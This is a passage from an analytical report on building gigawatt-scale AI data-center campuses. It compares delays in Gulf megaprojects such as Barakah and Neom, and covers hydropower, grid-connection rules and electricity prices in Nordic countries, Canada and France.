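These figures measure cost, which is an imperfect guide to delays. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared for a Swiss foundation, finds a correlation of only 0.39 between cost and schedule overruns. It also includes one of the few published distributions of delays. Of 200 nuclear projects, mostly power plants, half took at least 40% longer than planned and a fifth took more than twice as long.

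Extreme delays make the average delay longer than the median. Flyvbjerg's book *How Big Things Get Done* puts the average schedule overrun for nuclear plants at 65%, according to energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. A Boston University study found an average delay of 35 months for nuclear plants but only about a month for solar farms, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). Boston University also reports that solar and transmission projects often finish early.

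### The record in the Gulf

The table below lists eight large projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The slip ratios are measured from the main contract or, where there wasn't one, from the announcement or the start of construction. For unfinished projects, they show the slip to date.

| Project | Planned completion | Actual completion | Planned size | Delivered size | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
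| Noor Abu Dhabi solar farm | 2019 | 2019 | 350 MW when the tender began | 1.2 GW | about 1.0 |
| Al Dhafra solar farm | late 2022 | November 2023 | 2 GW | 2 GW | about 1.4 |
| Barakah nuclear plant | 2020 | September 2024 | 5.6 GW | 5.6 GW | 1.4 |
| Green hydrogen plant at Neom | 2025 | nearly complete in 2026 | about 4 GW of solar and wind | unfinished | at least 1.2 |
| Al Taweelah aluminum smelter, first phase | 2010 | around the end of 2010 | 700,000 tonnes a year | 750,000 tonnes a year | about 1.0 |
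| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | 2016 | unfinished | about 50,000 residents | a fraction of that | at least 2.3 |
| King Abdullah Economic City | 2035, a later target | unfinished | 2 million residents | under 10,000 in 2018 | none yet |
| The Line, at Neom | no firm date | halted until after 2030 | 9 million residents | no finished section | none |

Some developers date a project's completion from when it first produces power or metal, and others from full output or an opening ceremony. The choice can shift the date by several months.

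The power plants and the smelter reached at least their planned size, and the most delayed of them took about 40% longer than planned. The cities have mostly fallen short of their planned size. Abu Dhabi began building Masdar City in 2008 as a carbon-free town to be finished in eight years. After the financial crisis, the developer postponed completion to the 2020s and later to 2030. King Abdullah Economic City, which Saudi Arabia launched on the Red Sea coast in 2005, had less than 1% of its planned residents after 13 years.

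The smelter, now owned by Emirates Global Aluminium, is the closest of these to an AI campus in how it uses electricity. Its hundreds of similar cells must run day and night, passing current through molten salt to separate aluminum from oxygen. A second phase raised its capacity to about 1.3 million tonnes a year in 2014. At about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, that output requires a constant 2 GW, and the owner built gas plants beside the smelter to supply it. Abu Dhabi has already powered one industrial site on the scale of the largest campuses now under construction in the United States.

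### Barakah: four years late and complete

In December 2009, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation chose a South Korean consortium led by the utility Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors of the same design at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The contract was worth about $20.4 billion, much of it at a fixed price, and the reactors were supposed to start commercial operation one a year from 2017 to 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

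The country had no nuclear industry, so the government hired experienced foreigners at first. It made many preparations in parallel and copied a plant already under construction in South Korea. The regulator took 18 months to review the first construction application, and workers poured the first concrete in July 2012.

The next table gives each reactor's slip ratio from two starting points, with each planned date assumed to fall in the middle of the year. The construction dates come from the World Nuclear Association and Global Energy Monitor's *Barakah nuclear power plant*.

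| Reactor | First concrete | Planned operation | Commercial operation | Slip ratio from contract | Slip ratio from first concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2012 | 2017 | April 2021 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | April 2013 | 2018 | March 2022 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | September 2014 | 2019 | February 2023 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | September 2015 | 2020 | September 2024 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Every reactor was about four years late. That delay is a larger fraction of the planned schedule if the schedule is measured from first concrete, because this leaves out the years of design and licensing, which went roughly to plan.

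Much of the delay to Barakah's first reactor came after construction finished in March 2018. The operating company, Nawah, expected to load fuel that May, but the regulator made more than 400 adverse findings on Nawah's recent review of its own readiness. The findings covered technical, organizational and management problems. Part of the difficulty was that Arabic and Korean speakers had to work together in English. Nawah postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020 to finish training its operators, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

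Christer Viktorsson, the head of the UAE's nuclear regulator, saw no reason to hurry a plant that would run for 60 years or more. "So why rush for two months or three months or a year?" he asked, according to The National's *UAE's first nuclear power plant delayed until late 2019 or 2020*. He issued the license in February 2020, almost two years after the reactor was finished.

The team improved with practice, but not enough to make up the lost years. The fourth reactor took 40% less time than the first to go from operational readiness to commercial operation, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Unit 4 of Abu Dhabi's Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant begins commercial operations*.

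Under the fixed-price contract, the builders, rather than Abu Dhabi, have so far borne much of the cost of the delay. It added 1.4 trillion won (about $1 billion) in costs and pushed the project's cumulative return to -0.2%, Financial News reports, and it is unclear whether the UAE will reimburse any of the extra costs. KEPCO and its nuclear subsidiary took their dispute with each other over those costs to arbitration in London, according to The Korea Times (2026).

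Abu Dhabi nevertheless got the full plant it ordered, which produces about 40 TWh a year, a quarter of the country's electricity. The government kept paying for it through an oil-price collapse and a pandemic, which is good evidence that it finishes projects it has contracted for. An AI campus doesn't need a nuclear operating license, but its finished equipment could also sit idle for lack of government approval, for example if the halls are ready before the US approves the chip exports.

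### The Line: cut back after $64 billion

Neom is both a region in northwestern Saudi Arabia and the state-owned company that develops it. Its centerpiece was The Line, a planned pair of mirrored skyscrapers 500 meters tall and 170 kilometers long. According to The Independent's *Why it could be the end of The Line*, it would house nine million people without roads or emissions and cost $500 billion. Later cost projections exceeded $1 trillion.

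Neom cut its population targets before it stopped construction. Its executives once expected 1.5 million people to live in the region by 2030. They cut that to 300,000 in 2024 and have now cut it to 100,000 at most, according to Martin's *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (2026). In January 2026 The Line was on hold while its designers reworked it, according to The Business Times' *Saudi Arabia’s pullback spreads, from Neom to World Cup stadiums*. By May, Neom had postponed further work on it until after 2030. Saudi Arabia has also shelved the 2034 World Cup stadium planned for The Line, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia shelves 2034 World Cup venue NEOM Stadium*.

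Saudi Arabia has spent $64 billion on Neom so far, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Saudi’s NEOM faces $16 billion bill to cancel NEOM contracts*. At Epoch AI's prices, the same money would build and equip about 1.7 GW of data centers. Neom's spending has produced little beyond the port and other parts of Oxagon and an $8.4 billion hydrogen plant that is close to completion. Neom's budget for 2026 to 2030 sets aside $16 billion for canceling contracts and less than $11 billion for new development. The cancellation bill may change, because Neom is still negotiating with its contractors.

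Private money for The Line never came in as planned. The government hoped private and foreign investors would pay for half of the project, but those investors doubted it was feasible, according to JawaPos' *Saudi Pangkas Ambisi Proyek Kota Futuristis Neom, Fokus Beralih ke Profit* (2026). Budget deficits forced a review even before the war with Iran. Neom's one finished resort, the yachting island of Sindalah, opened in 2024, three years late, and closed soon after its launch party.

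The Line still officially exists. The annual report of PIF, which owns Neom, describes the ambition as unchanged and the construction as phased, and PIF's governor said in April that the fund hadn't canceled any projects. But The Line can't be used to calculate a slip ratio because it has no completion date.

In *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, Shihabi (2026), who has sat on Neom's advisory board, defends the cutback as a sign of strength because the government was willing to change its original plan. He has a point, since finishing The Line would have wasted far more money than stopping it. But a government that changes course easily is a risk for an AI developer that needs a gigawatt of power by a certain date.

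AI projects benefit from the change for now. Neom is spending most of its remaining development money on Oxagon and its utilities, partly to attract companies that build data centers. AI projects could lose that priority just as quickly if oil revenue falls or tenants don't come.

### What kind of project is an AI campus?

Flyvbjerg's 23 categories don't include data centers, so a forecaster has to decide which finished projects a campus resembles, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice.

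The argument for comparing AI campuses to solar farms and smelters is that they involve repetitive work and have a customer. A campus consists of similar halls filled with identical racks, so a crew that has finished one hall can move on to the next. A partly finished campus is also useful, unlike a partly finished reactor. If a tenant has signed a lease, the owner can borrow against it and loses rent for every month of delay. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi fit this description well, since they went from cleared land to equipment on the roof in about a year.

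However, modular halls still depend on a substation and a gas plant, which are large single items, and on chips that need an export license. A training run can't start until all of these are in place. If power, building, chips and license each had an 80% chance of being on time, and the risks were independent, all four would be on time in only 41% of cases.

The data-center industry planned to open 110 data centers in 2025, but 26% were late and another 10% quietly got new dates, according to a Sightline Climate study reported by Semafor. That leaves at most 64% on schedule. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's warning that up to half of the world's projects planned for 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 GW due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

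SemiAnalysis' *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter* objects that Sightline's data covers mainly large, publicly announced projects, many of them speculative and from inexperienced developers. The two biggest cloud companies have more capacity under construction in the United States than Sightline counts for the whole country. This is a good reason not to apply Sightline's numbers to Microsoft or Amazon, but the objection is weaker for the Gulf, where the planned projects are also very large and publicly announced, and where Khazna has never run a site of this size.

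The comparison with new cities applies to capacity that has no tenant. A master plan for 5 GW, like a plan for a city, consists of reserved land and a guess about how many customers will come. The developer builds in phases and can stop after any of them. King Abdullah Economic City had roads, a port and empty plots but lacked residents. The planned capacity of Oxagon's data center has already shrunk from 1.5 GW by 2028 to 100 MW.

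But a campus can recover from this more easily than a city. A city needs hundreds of thousands of families to move in, while a campus can lease a gigawatt to a single cloud company. Such a lease can turn a speculative plan into a project much more like a smelter within a few months.

It makes sense to forecast a campus in two parts. Halls with a tenant, a builder and a power contract belong with industrial plants, and a forecaster can apply a slip ratio to their schedules. Capacity without a tenant belongs with the cities, where the main uncertainty is how much anyone will build, and a slip ratio can't estimate that.

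### Low, middle and high slip ratios

Eight projects are too few for reliable statistics, and they aren't a random sample. The table includes The Line and Masdar City partly because they are famous, while ordinary factories that opened on time rarely make the news, so it may overstate typical delays. Leaving out the unfinished cities would understate them, because the worst delays are in projects that are never finished.

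The planned dates are also a problem, because some come from signed contracts with penalties and others from a speech or a brochure. A project that misses a date from a brochure may never have had a real schedule. A developer who learns from a delay can also add a year to the next plan, which improves the ratio of actual to planned duration without getting anything built sooner.

With those limits in mind, these are reasonable values for the contracted part of a Gulf campus:

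| Case | Slip ratio | A three-year plan takes | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 3 years | Noor Abu Dhabi and the Al Taweelah smelter |
| Middle | 1.4 | 4.2 years | the Al Dhafra solar farm, Barakah counted from its contract, and the middle case among 200 nuclear projects |
| High | 2.0 | 6 years | Barakah counted from first concrete, and the slowest fifth of those nuclear projects |

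The middle value is probably too pessimistic for the buildings alone, since the first two in Abu Dhabi may still open in the year the partners promised. But a training run also needs power plants, substations and imported chips, which are more likely to be late than the buildings. The ratio applies to the whole planned duration from the contract or the start of construction, including time already elapsed.

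## Hydropower regions of the north

Quebec began trying to attract data centers in 2016 with cheap hydropower and a cold climate, according to Mondaq's *Centres de données au Québec*. Quebec now requires a minister's approval for each large data center. British Columbia makes AI companies compete for a capped amount of electricity, and Norway stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centers in November 2026. These regions still have some of the cheapest low-carbon power in the world, but other customers have a claim on most of it. The largest known data-center projects under construction there are a few hundred megawatts each.

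### How a reservoir supplies a constant load

A hydropower plant's output depends on how far the water falls and how much of it flows. If a dam has a 300-meter fall and its machinery is 90% efficient, a campus that draws 1 GW needs this flow:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 300 m × 0.9) ≈ 378 m³ per second

That is about 12 cubic kilometers of water a year. Operators can change the flow within minutes, so a plant with a full reservoir can power a campus at any hour.

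Most of the water arrives as rain and snowmelt between spring and fall, while homes with electric heating need the most power in January. If 70% of a year's water arrives in five months, a campus with constant demand uses only 42% of its yearly energy in those months, so the reservoir has to store 28% of the year's water for the other seven. For a 1 GW campus, that is about 2.5 TWh. Norway's reservoirs hold about 87 TWh when full, some 4,600 times as much as the batteries of Masdar's solar plant in Abu Dhabi.

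Reservoir storage is sufficient in a normal year. The problems are dry years, growing demand from other customers, and the transmission lines between the dams and the campus.

### Norway's surplus

Norway generates about 155 TWh a year, roughly 90% of it from hydropower, and exports what it doesn't use. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* forecasts net exports of 14.3 TWh in 2027, assuming normal rainfall:

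14.3 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.6 GW

Rystad Energy expects Norway's net power exports to fall to 4.1 TWh by 2030, an average of less than 0.5 GW, as data centers and other customers use more. Current exports look like more than enough for a 1 GW campus, but adding one to that forecast would make Norway a net importer even with normal rainfall.

A dry year could do the same much sooner. Norwegian hydropower plants produce about 140 TWh in a normal year, so 10% less water would wipe out the surplus forecast for 2027. Rystad Energy warns that winter prices could then reach about €290 per megawatt-hour. Power for a 1 GW campus would cost about €210 million for 30 days at that price. Spread over five years, its servers cost around $430 million a month, so the owner would probably keep them running. A long-term fixed-price contract would protect the owner from high prices but not from a physical shortage.

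Transmission is the tightest limit in northern Norway, where the country's power is cheapest. In *Svarbrev* (2026), a letter to the energy regulator, the state-owned grid operator Statnett explains why it paused new reservations above 5 MW north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle. It had already reserved about 1,150 MW there for new customers, and the lines into the region can import only a limited amount of power when local plants produce too little. Some of those customers may drop out, particularly hydrogen and ammonia projects. In a companion letter, Statnett (2026) writes that it wants to reduce risk by not reassigning their capacity.

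Helgeland, the district just south of Svartisen, still has a power surplus. Statnett has also reserved about 1,000 MW there and expects that even part of that demand would use up the surplus. A new line to Sweden would make room for about 700 MW of extra consumption. Valle (2026) reports in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the data-center developer Nscale wants up to 1 GW in Helgeland, but the queue is full and someone would have to leave it first.

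Norway has a power surplus of 1.6 GW averaged over the year, but it is offering no new firm power in the far north.

### Norway's queue rules

Every customer in Norway has a right to a grid connection. According to Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website, if the grid can't carry the new load safely, the customer must wait for the grid company to strengthen it and pay for some or all of the work. Grid companies must allocate capacity objectively, so they can't favor a smelter over a data center just because it employs more people. A Regjeringen document on a proposed change to the law argues for a national security exception, which would help arms factories.

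By November, data centers had asked for about 34 GW, compared with a national peak demand of about 25 GW. Only 0.8 GW was connected, according to Rystad Energy. Another 4.2 GW was reserved, 10.8 GW was in the queue, and the rest was at the inquiry stage.

On November 9, Statnett, Norway's grid operator, stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centers anywhere in the country. The pause will end by August 1, 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026), which cites Statnett's announcement. Rystad Energy expects it to last at least until then. About half of the queue is for power by the end of 2028, which Rystad considers unachievable.

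Projects with reservations keep them but still need technical approval before they can connect. Sævold (2026) reports in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only six of the 24 reservations due to take effect by August 1 can go ahead as normal.

Statnett is using the time to write technical requirements, including when a data center must stay connected during a grid fault and how fast its consumption may change. The second requirement matters for training runs, because the chips work in step and a large cluster's power draw can jump or drop by many megawatts within seconds. Nscale Norway commented on an earlier draft of such rules in *Høringsinnspill for oppdatering av NVF*, because the rules affect how it designs its halls.

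Statnett has also consulted on stricter tests of whether projects above 100 MW are ready to build. Many respondents wanted projects already in the queue to keep their places, according to a Statnett summary. After the November pause, the head of the industry association, Reynir Johannesson, warned that companies could build their data centers abroad, as reported in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026).

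### The Narvik project

Norway's best-known AI site is at Kvandal, near the Arctic port of Narvik. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced it as Stargate Norway in July 2025. According to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, they planned 230 MW at first and 520 MW later, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. ITPro describes the chips as Rubin, but 100,000 Rubin chips in VR200 racks would draw about 313 MW, more than the initial 230 MW. The plan fits the older GB300 generation much better.

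Nscale and Aker owned the project through a joint venture. In March 2026 Nscale took over the whole venture, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder.

A month later, Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the Narvik site, agreed to rent more capacity there in place of OpenAI. OpenAI had negotiated for the capacity but never concluded an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Nscale (2026) announced that the new deal would bring more than 30,000 additional Rubin chips to the 230 MW campus in 2027. OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get computing there through Microsoft, so it may still use some of the chips.

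Nscale has contracted power for the site at 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a European average of 10 cents, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which relays reporting by TIME.

By September 2026 the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 MW. It had started work and expected to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). The 30,000 additional chips would need about 94 MW in VR200 racks, which would leave little capacity in the three buildings for the chips Microsoft ordered earlier. Nscale therefore probably has to build more of the 230 MW to fulfill both orders.

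Later that month the Norwegian energy directorate, NVE, warned Nscale that it could be fined. NVE believes Nscale started building without submitting the required analysis of how others could use the waste heat, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). A fine is unlikely to matter much to a project of this size.

Nscale's record elsewhere in Norway is a better reason to expect delays. Its 30 MW site at Glomfjord is about six months late and has only 6.4 MW running, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. The causes include slow construction, restrictions by local authorities, an electrical fire and leaks in the cooling system. Jalopnik's *Data Center Builder Puts Construction Workers In Barge*, citing Bloomberg, adds that a high-voltage cable lay outdoors for six months before workers connected it. The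 five data centers Nscale operates total 55 MW, so Narvik would more than quadruple its capacity.

As of early December 2026, Narvik has 100 MW under construction and nothing due to run before 2027, although it was supposed to have 100,000 chips by now.

Nscale has cheap Arctic hydropower but is building its largest campus in the United States, where it found it easier to get a gigawatt from gas. In March it signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for a 1.35 GW campus in West Virginia, powered by gas and with about 430,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). Fenstad reports that the campus should open in late 2027 and has since won a six-year contract worth $45 billion, apparently with Anthropic.

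Norway has a larger data-center project than Narvik. According to Rystad Energy, satellite images show new construction for about half of the 1.5 GW due in the country in 2027 and 2028, and a single project accounts for most of that half. That project must therefore exceed about 375 MW. Rystad Energy doesn't name it or say whether it is for AI.

### Northern Sweden and Iceland

Northern Sweden has a much larger surplus than Norway. Its rivers and wind farms generate roughly 80 TWh a year, and the region uses about a third of that. The remaining 50 TWh or so equals nearly 6 GW of constant power. Wholesale prices have recently averaged around 2 to 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour before grid charges.

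But southern Sweden depends on northern Sweden's surplus power, especially in winter. Statnett also writes that northern Norway would have to import mainly from northern Sweden if its own demand grows as planned, so both countries are counting on some of the same surplus. A one-gigawatt campus would use nearly a fifth of that surplus.

The local grid is another obstacle. New Swedish transmission lines have typically taken about ten years from planning to operation, and steel and mining companies are waiting for several lines planned in the far north. The region's best-known data center, Meta's in Luleå, has run since 2013 and is on the order of 100 MW. A developer might get power sooner by taking over the connection of a factory that has closed or was never finished.

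Iceland is far too small for the largest training campuses. It generates about 20 TWh a year, some 70% of it from hydropower and most of the rest from geothermal energy, and a 1 GW campus would use 44% of the total. Iceland has no cable to another country, so it can't import power in a dry year. In several recent winters the state power company, Landsvirkjun, cut deliveries to smelters and data centers because its reservoirs were low. Large customers pay roughly 3 to 5 US cents per kWh. The largest data centers, near Keflavík, use tens of megawatts each, and a new customer of even 100 MW would probably have to wait for new power plants. The next dam on the river Þjórsá will add only 95 MW, after more than two decades of planning and a court fight over its permit.

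### Quebec

The state-owned utility Hydro-Québec supplies about 200 TWh a year, including power it buys from Labrador. Electric heating pushes demand above 40 GW on the coldest mornings, roughly twice the summer level. Dry years cut Hydro-Québec's exports by more than half between 2022 and 2024, and it no longer has its old surpluses, according to Le Journal de Joliette's *L'ouverture aux centres de données d'Hydro-Québec inquiète les industriels*.

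Since 2023, Quebec has required a minister's authorization for every new project of 5 MW or more. Five megawatts can power only about 27 GB300 racks, so the rule covers every large AI site. The government selects projects by their benefit to the province, and an energy law passed in June 2025 gave it more control over who gets electricity.

Quebec's data centers together use about 200 MW at peak. In *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026), Hydro-Québec expects that to reach about 1,000 MW by 2035. A single gigawatt campus would use more than the expected increase.

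Hydro-Québec also wants to charge large data centers an average of 13 Canadian cents (about 9 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, almost double their current rate. In October a judge struck down two government decrees supporting the increase, according to MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The ruling left the proposal in place, and the energy regulator will hold more hearings in December.

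At 9 cents, a campus with 1 GW of IT load would pay about $500 million to $600 million a year more than at Narvik's prices. That is around 1.5% of the cost of building and equipping it, which a developer in a hurry might accept. The need for the minister's approval is a bigger obstacle. However, the government can also sign special contracts with individual rates, according to Jocelyn Allard, head of the association of industrial electricity users. If Quebec's new Parti Québécois government wanted a gigawatt campus, it could give one priority over other customers, though it would still need enough power to supply it in January.

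### British Columbia

British Columbia has the clearest limit on power for new AI data centers. For two years from February 1, 2026, the provincial utility BC Hydro can offer them at most 300 MW in total, plus any part of a separate 100 MW that other data centers don't use. No project can get more than 145 MW, according to Mondaq's *Data Centre Regulation In British Columbia*. At a PUE of 1.25, 145 MW is enough for about 37,000 chips in VR200 racks, roughly a third of a large training cluster.

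In British Columbia, AI and data center companies compete for power by showing economic, environmental and community benefits, and by keeping data under Canadian control. Gas export plants, forestry and mining don't have to compete, according to Global News' *B.C. government launches selection process for AI, data centre projects*. The province's energy minister, Adrian Dix, cited rising bills in American states with many data centers. Applications closed in March, and the government expected to notify the winners by early fall.

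The largest known AI project is a cluster planned by the telecom company TELUS. It would start at 85 MW and grow to 150 MW and more than 60,000 Nvidia chips by 2032 (Gupta, *BC's new data centre cluster sparks new discussion of 'sovereign' AI push*). TELUS would spread it over three sites in two cities rather than build a single campus.

British Columbia generates about 60 TWh a year and has had to import power in recent dry years. Large industrial customers pay around 5 US cents per kWh. BC Hydro also has trouble delivering power where and when it is needed. It is buying at least 100 MW of batteries to help Vancouver Island meet peak demand, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *BC Hydro to build Vancouver Island battery energy storage* (2026).

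### Churchill Falls and Gull Island

Labrador, the mainland part of the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, has one of the world's largest hydropower plants and fewer than 30,000 people. The plant, Churchill Falls, can produce 5.4 GW, but a 1969 contract gives Hydro-Québec most of its output until 2041 for about 0.2 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. Labrador keeps roughly 500 MW, and its towns and iron mines need much of that in winter. It has no known AI site of any size.

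In December 2024, Quebec and Newfoundland and Labrador signed a nonbinding memorandum to replace their Churchill Falls power contract. Quebec would pay an average of about 5.9 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. Together the provinces would add about 1.65 GW at Churchill Falls and build a 2.25 GW dam downstream at Gull Island. The new plants would start in the mid-2030s, and Hydro-Québec would buy most of their power.

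Both provinces have elected new governments since then, so even the mid-2030s are uncertain. The delay at Muskrat Falls, the most recent dam on the river, also supports a cautious forecast. Newfoundland and Labrador approved it in 2012 and planned to finish in about five years, but the plant and its transmission line took more than ten, about twice as long as planned.

### Who else wants the power

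A gigawatt can run one AI campus or a smelter that makes about 600,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. Aluminum companies came to Norway, Iceland and Quebec for cheap hydropower decades before AI developers did, and Iceland's three smelters use nearly two thirds of its electricity. Smelters employ more people per megawatt than data centers do, which gives them political support in small towns.

Newer industries want the same power. In northern Sweden, Stegra's steel plant at Boden needs hundreds of megawatts to make hydrogen, which replaces coal. Battery makers have been less reliable customers. Northvolt, which had a factory in northern Sweden and planned another in Quebec, went bankrupt in 2025.

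Existing industry in Quebec already has trouble getting power to expand. Norma Kozhaya, chief economist of the employers' council, told La Presse Canadienne that data centers shouldn't get power ahead of other companies just because they pay more. Households worry mainly about their bills, especially where they heat with electricity. In a dry Norwegian winter with power at €290 per megawatt-hour, politicians could easily blame any large data center.

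Indigenous communities have a different claim, because many of the dams and wind farms stand on their land. The Churchill Falls reservoir flooded Innu hunting grounds without the Innu's consent. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that two wind farms at Fosen violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders, years after the turbines started running. Developers of new power plants therefore need early agreements with these communities.

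British Columbia now builds such agreements into its power contracts. *Power Perspectives 2026* (McCarthy Tétrault, 2026) reports that Indigenous communities own 49% to 51% of each of the ten wind and solar projects that won contracts in the province's 2024 tender. The West Moberly First Nations, who fought the province's Site C dam in court, are majority owners of a 251 MW wind farm due in 2032 (Innergex, 2026). These partnerships make lawsuits less likely, but the projects still take years to deliver power.

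### A gigawatt at one site

The next table compares the regions. The last column is a rough judgment, based on present rules and plans.

| Region | Generation per year | Price in US cents per kWh | Largest known data-center block | When one site could get 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 155 TWh | 3–4 at Narvik | over 375 MW, under construction | early 2030s at best |
| Northern Sweden | 80 TWh | 2–3 wholesale | around 100 MW, running | around 2030, at southern Sweden's expense |
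| Iceland | 20 TWh | 3–5 | tens of MW, running | not in sight |
| Quebec | 200 TWh | 9, proposed | under 200 MW, running | 2030s, by special contract |
| British Columbia | 60 TWh | 5 | 85 MW, planned over three sites | not under the current cap |
| Labrador | 35–40 TWh | 4, Quebec's price in the memorandum | none known | mid-2030s or later |

New dams won't change this soon. Site C in British Columbia took a decade to build. Its capacity is 1.1 GW, but the river supplies only enough water for an average of about 580 MW. Gull Island would average nearly 1.4 GW. Wind farms are quicker to build, and reservoirs can save water while the wind blows. The ten projects in British Columbia's 2024 tender will supply almost 5 TWh a year, or 570 MW on average, but their guaranteed start dates run from October 2028 to October 2031.

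A foreign site opening in mid-2028 needs about 2.8 GW of site power to beat Fairwater's planned capacity. No northern hydropower region is likely to supply a third of that to a new campus by then. The regions' cheap power suits sites of 100 to 400 MW, which can train large models, though not the largest ones.

Some hydro-rich countries farther south have more power to spare. Paraguay owns half of the 14 GW Itaipú dam on its border with Brazil, and its peak demand is only about 5 GW. Ethiopia opened a dam of about 5 GW on the Blue Nile in 2025. Either could supply a gigawatt in theory, but Paraguay's own demand is growing fast enough to use up its share of Itaipú in the early 2030s, and about half of Ethiopians still have no electricity. Both countries would also need stronger grids around the site and a developer willing to train there. Neither has an AI campus close to that size.

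## France and Alberta: nuclear surplus and private gas

France has a large surplus of nuclear power, and Alberta has cheap natural gas and a policy that favors data centers that build their own power plants. Either could in principle power a larger site than the hydropower regions can. But France's most advanced campus has a contract for only 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW by the end of 2029, and Alberta's most famous project, the 7.5 GW Wonder Valley, has no tenant. The largest site under construction in either place is a 1 GW data center for Meta near Edmonton.

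### France's surplus

In 2025 France exported 92.3 TWh more electricity than it imported, up from 89.0 TWh the year before, according to RTE's *BE 2025*, a review by the company that runs the national transmission grid. That is more than six times the net exports Rystad Energy forecasts for Norway in 2027:

92.3 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 GW

About 70% of French electricity comes from reactors that the state utility EDF runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank to spend up to $87 billion on French AI data centers*. Supply is tightest on cold winter evenings because many French homes have electric heating. Each degree of cold adds roughly 2.4 GW to demand, so a 1.4 GW campus would add about as much as a half-degree drop in temperature. France was a net exporter 98% of the time in 2024, according to Enerdata's *France exported a record level of electricity in 2024*, so it was a net importer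 for only about 175 hours.

The surplus is recent, though. Net exports were only 50 TWh in 2023, according to official statistics in Euro-énergie (2026), and in 2022 France was a net importer because EDF had shut many reactors to check for cracked pipes. Data centers could use up the surplus. Companies pledged about 10 GW of them at a government investment summit in June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*). At full load, 10 GW would use 88 TWh a year, nearly everything France now exports.

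RTE values the 2025 exports at €5.4 billion. That is about €58 per megawatt-hour, or just under 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, before grid charges.

### The fast track

A national surplus doesn't help a campus that can't connect to the grid. Data centers in the most crowded parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*). Speculative projects clog the queue there too.

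In May 2025 the French energy regulator, CRE, approved a separate procedure for very large loads, which aims to connect them in three to four years. Under CRE's *Délibération N°2025-120* (2025), the state picks a site with dozens of hectares near a 400-kilovolt line, the highest voltage on the grid, after the grid operator RTE confirms that the grid can supply it. RTE then reserves the capacity for nine months, or twelve at most, while the body in charge of the land chooses a developer. The developer pays 30% of the connection cost on signing and can lose the capacity if it doesn't get a building permit within 16 months. It pays another 60% once it has the permit and the rest when the connection is ready.

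The developer also gets firm power before RTE has finished strengthening the surrounding grid. If lines would overload in the meantime, RTE has to prevent it, for example by paying power plants elsewhere to change their output, and it charges the data center for the cost.

The French state had listed 35 suitable sites by February 2025, six of them on EDF's land, according to EDF's *Énergies des territoires numéro 18* (2025). A year later it had listed 63, with a theoretical total of 28.6 GW, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA* (2026). RTE plans to use the fast track for five projects of 700 to 2,000 MW each and to connect them in 2028 and 2029, according to Review Energy's *France to invest 8 billion by 2030 to accelerate grid connections*.

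EDF's own sites, several of them former power stations, are smaller. At Bouchain, in the north, EDF chose the Japanese investment company SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400 MW data center. At Montereau, southeast of Paris, it entered exclusive talks with the French operator OpCore over several hundred megawatts. EDF opened bidding for another site, Creys-Mépieu, in July 2026, according to its *CEI data centers* (2026). These are big projects for France, where the most powerful data center in 2025 had 250 MW, but a gigawatt campus would need a different site.

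### Fouju

The best test of the French route is Campus IA at Fouju, a village of about 650 people southeast of Paris. Its backers announced it on May 19, 2025, four days after the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, and Emirati money supports both. The owners are the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral, and Nvidia. They planned for the campus to eventually reach 1.4 GW, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025).

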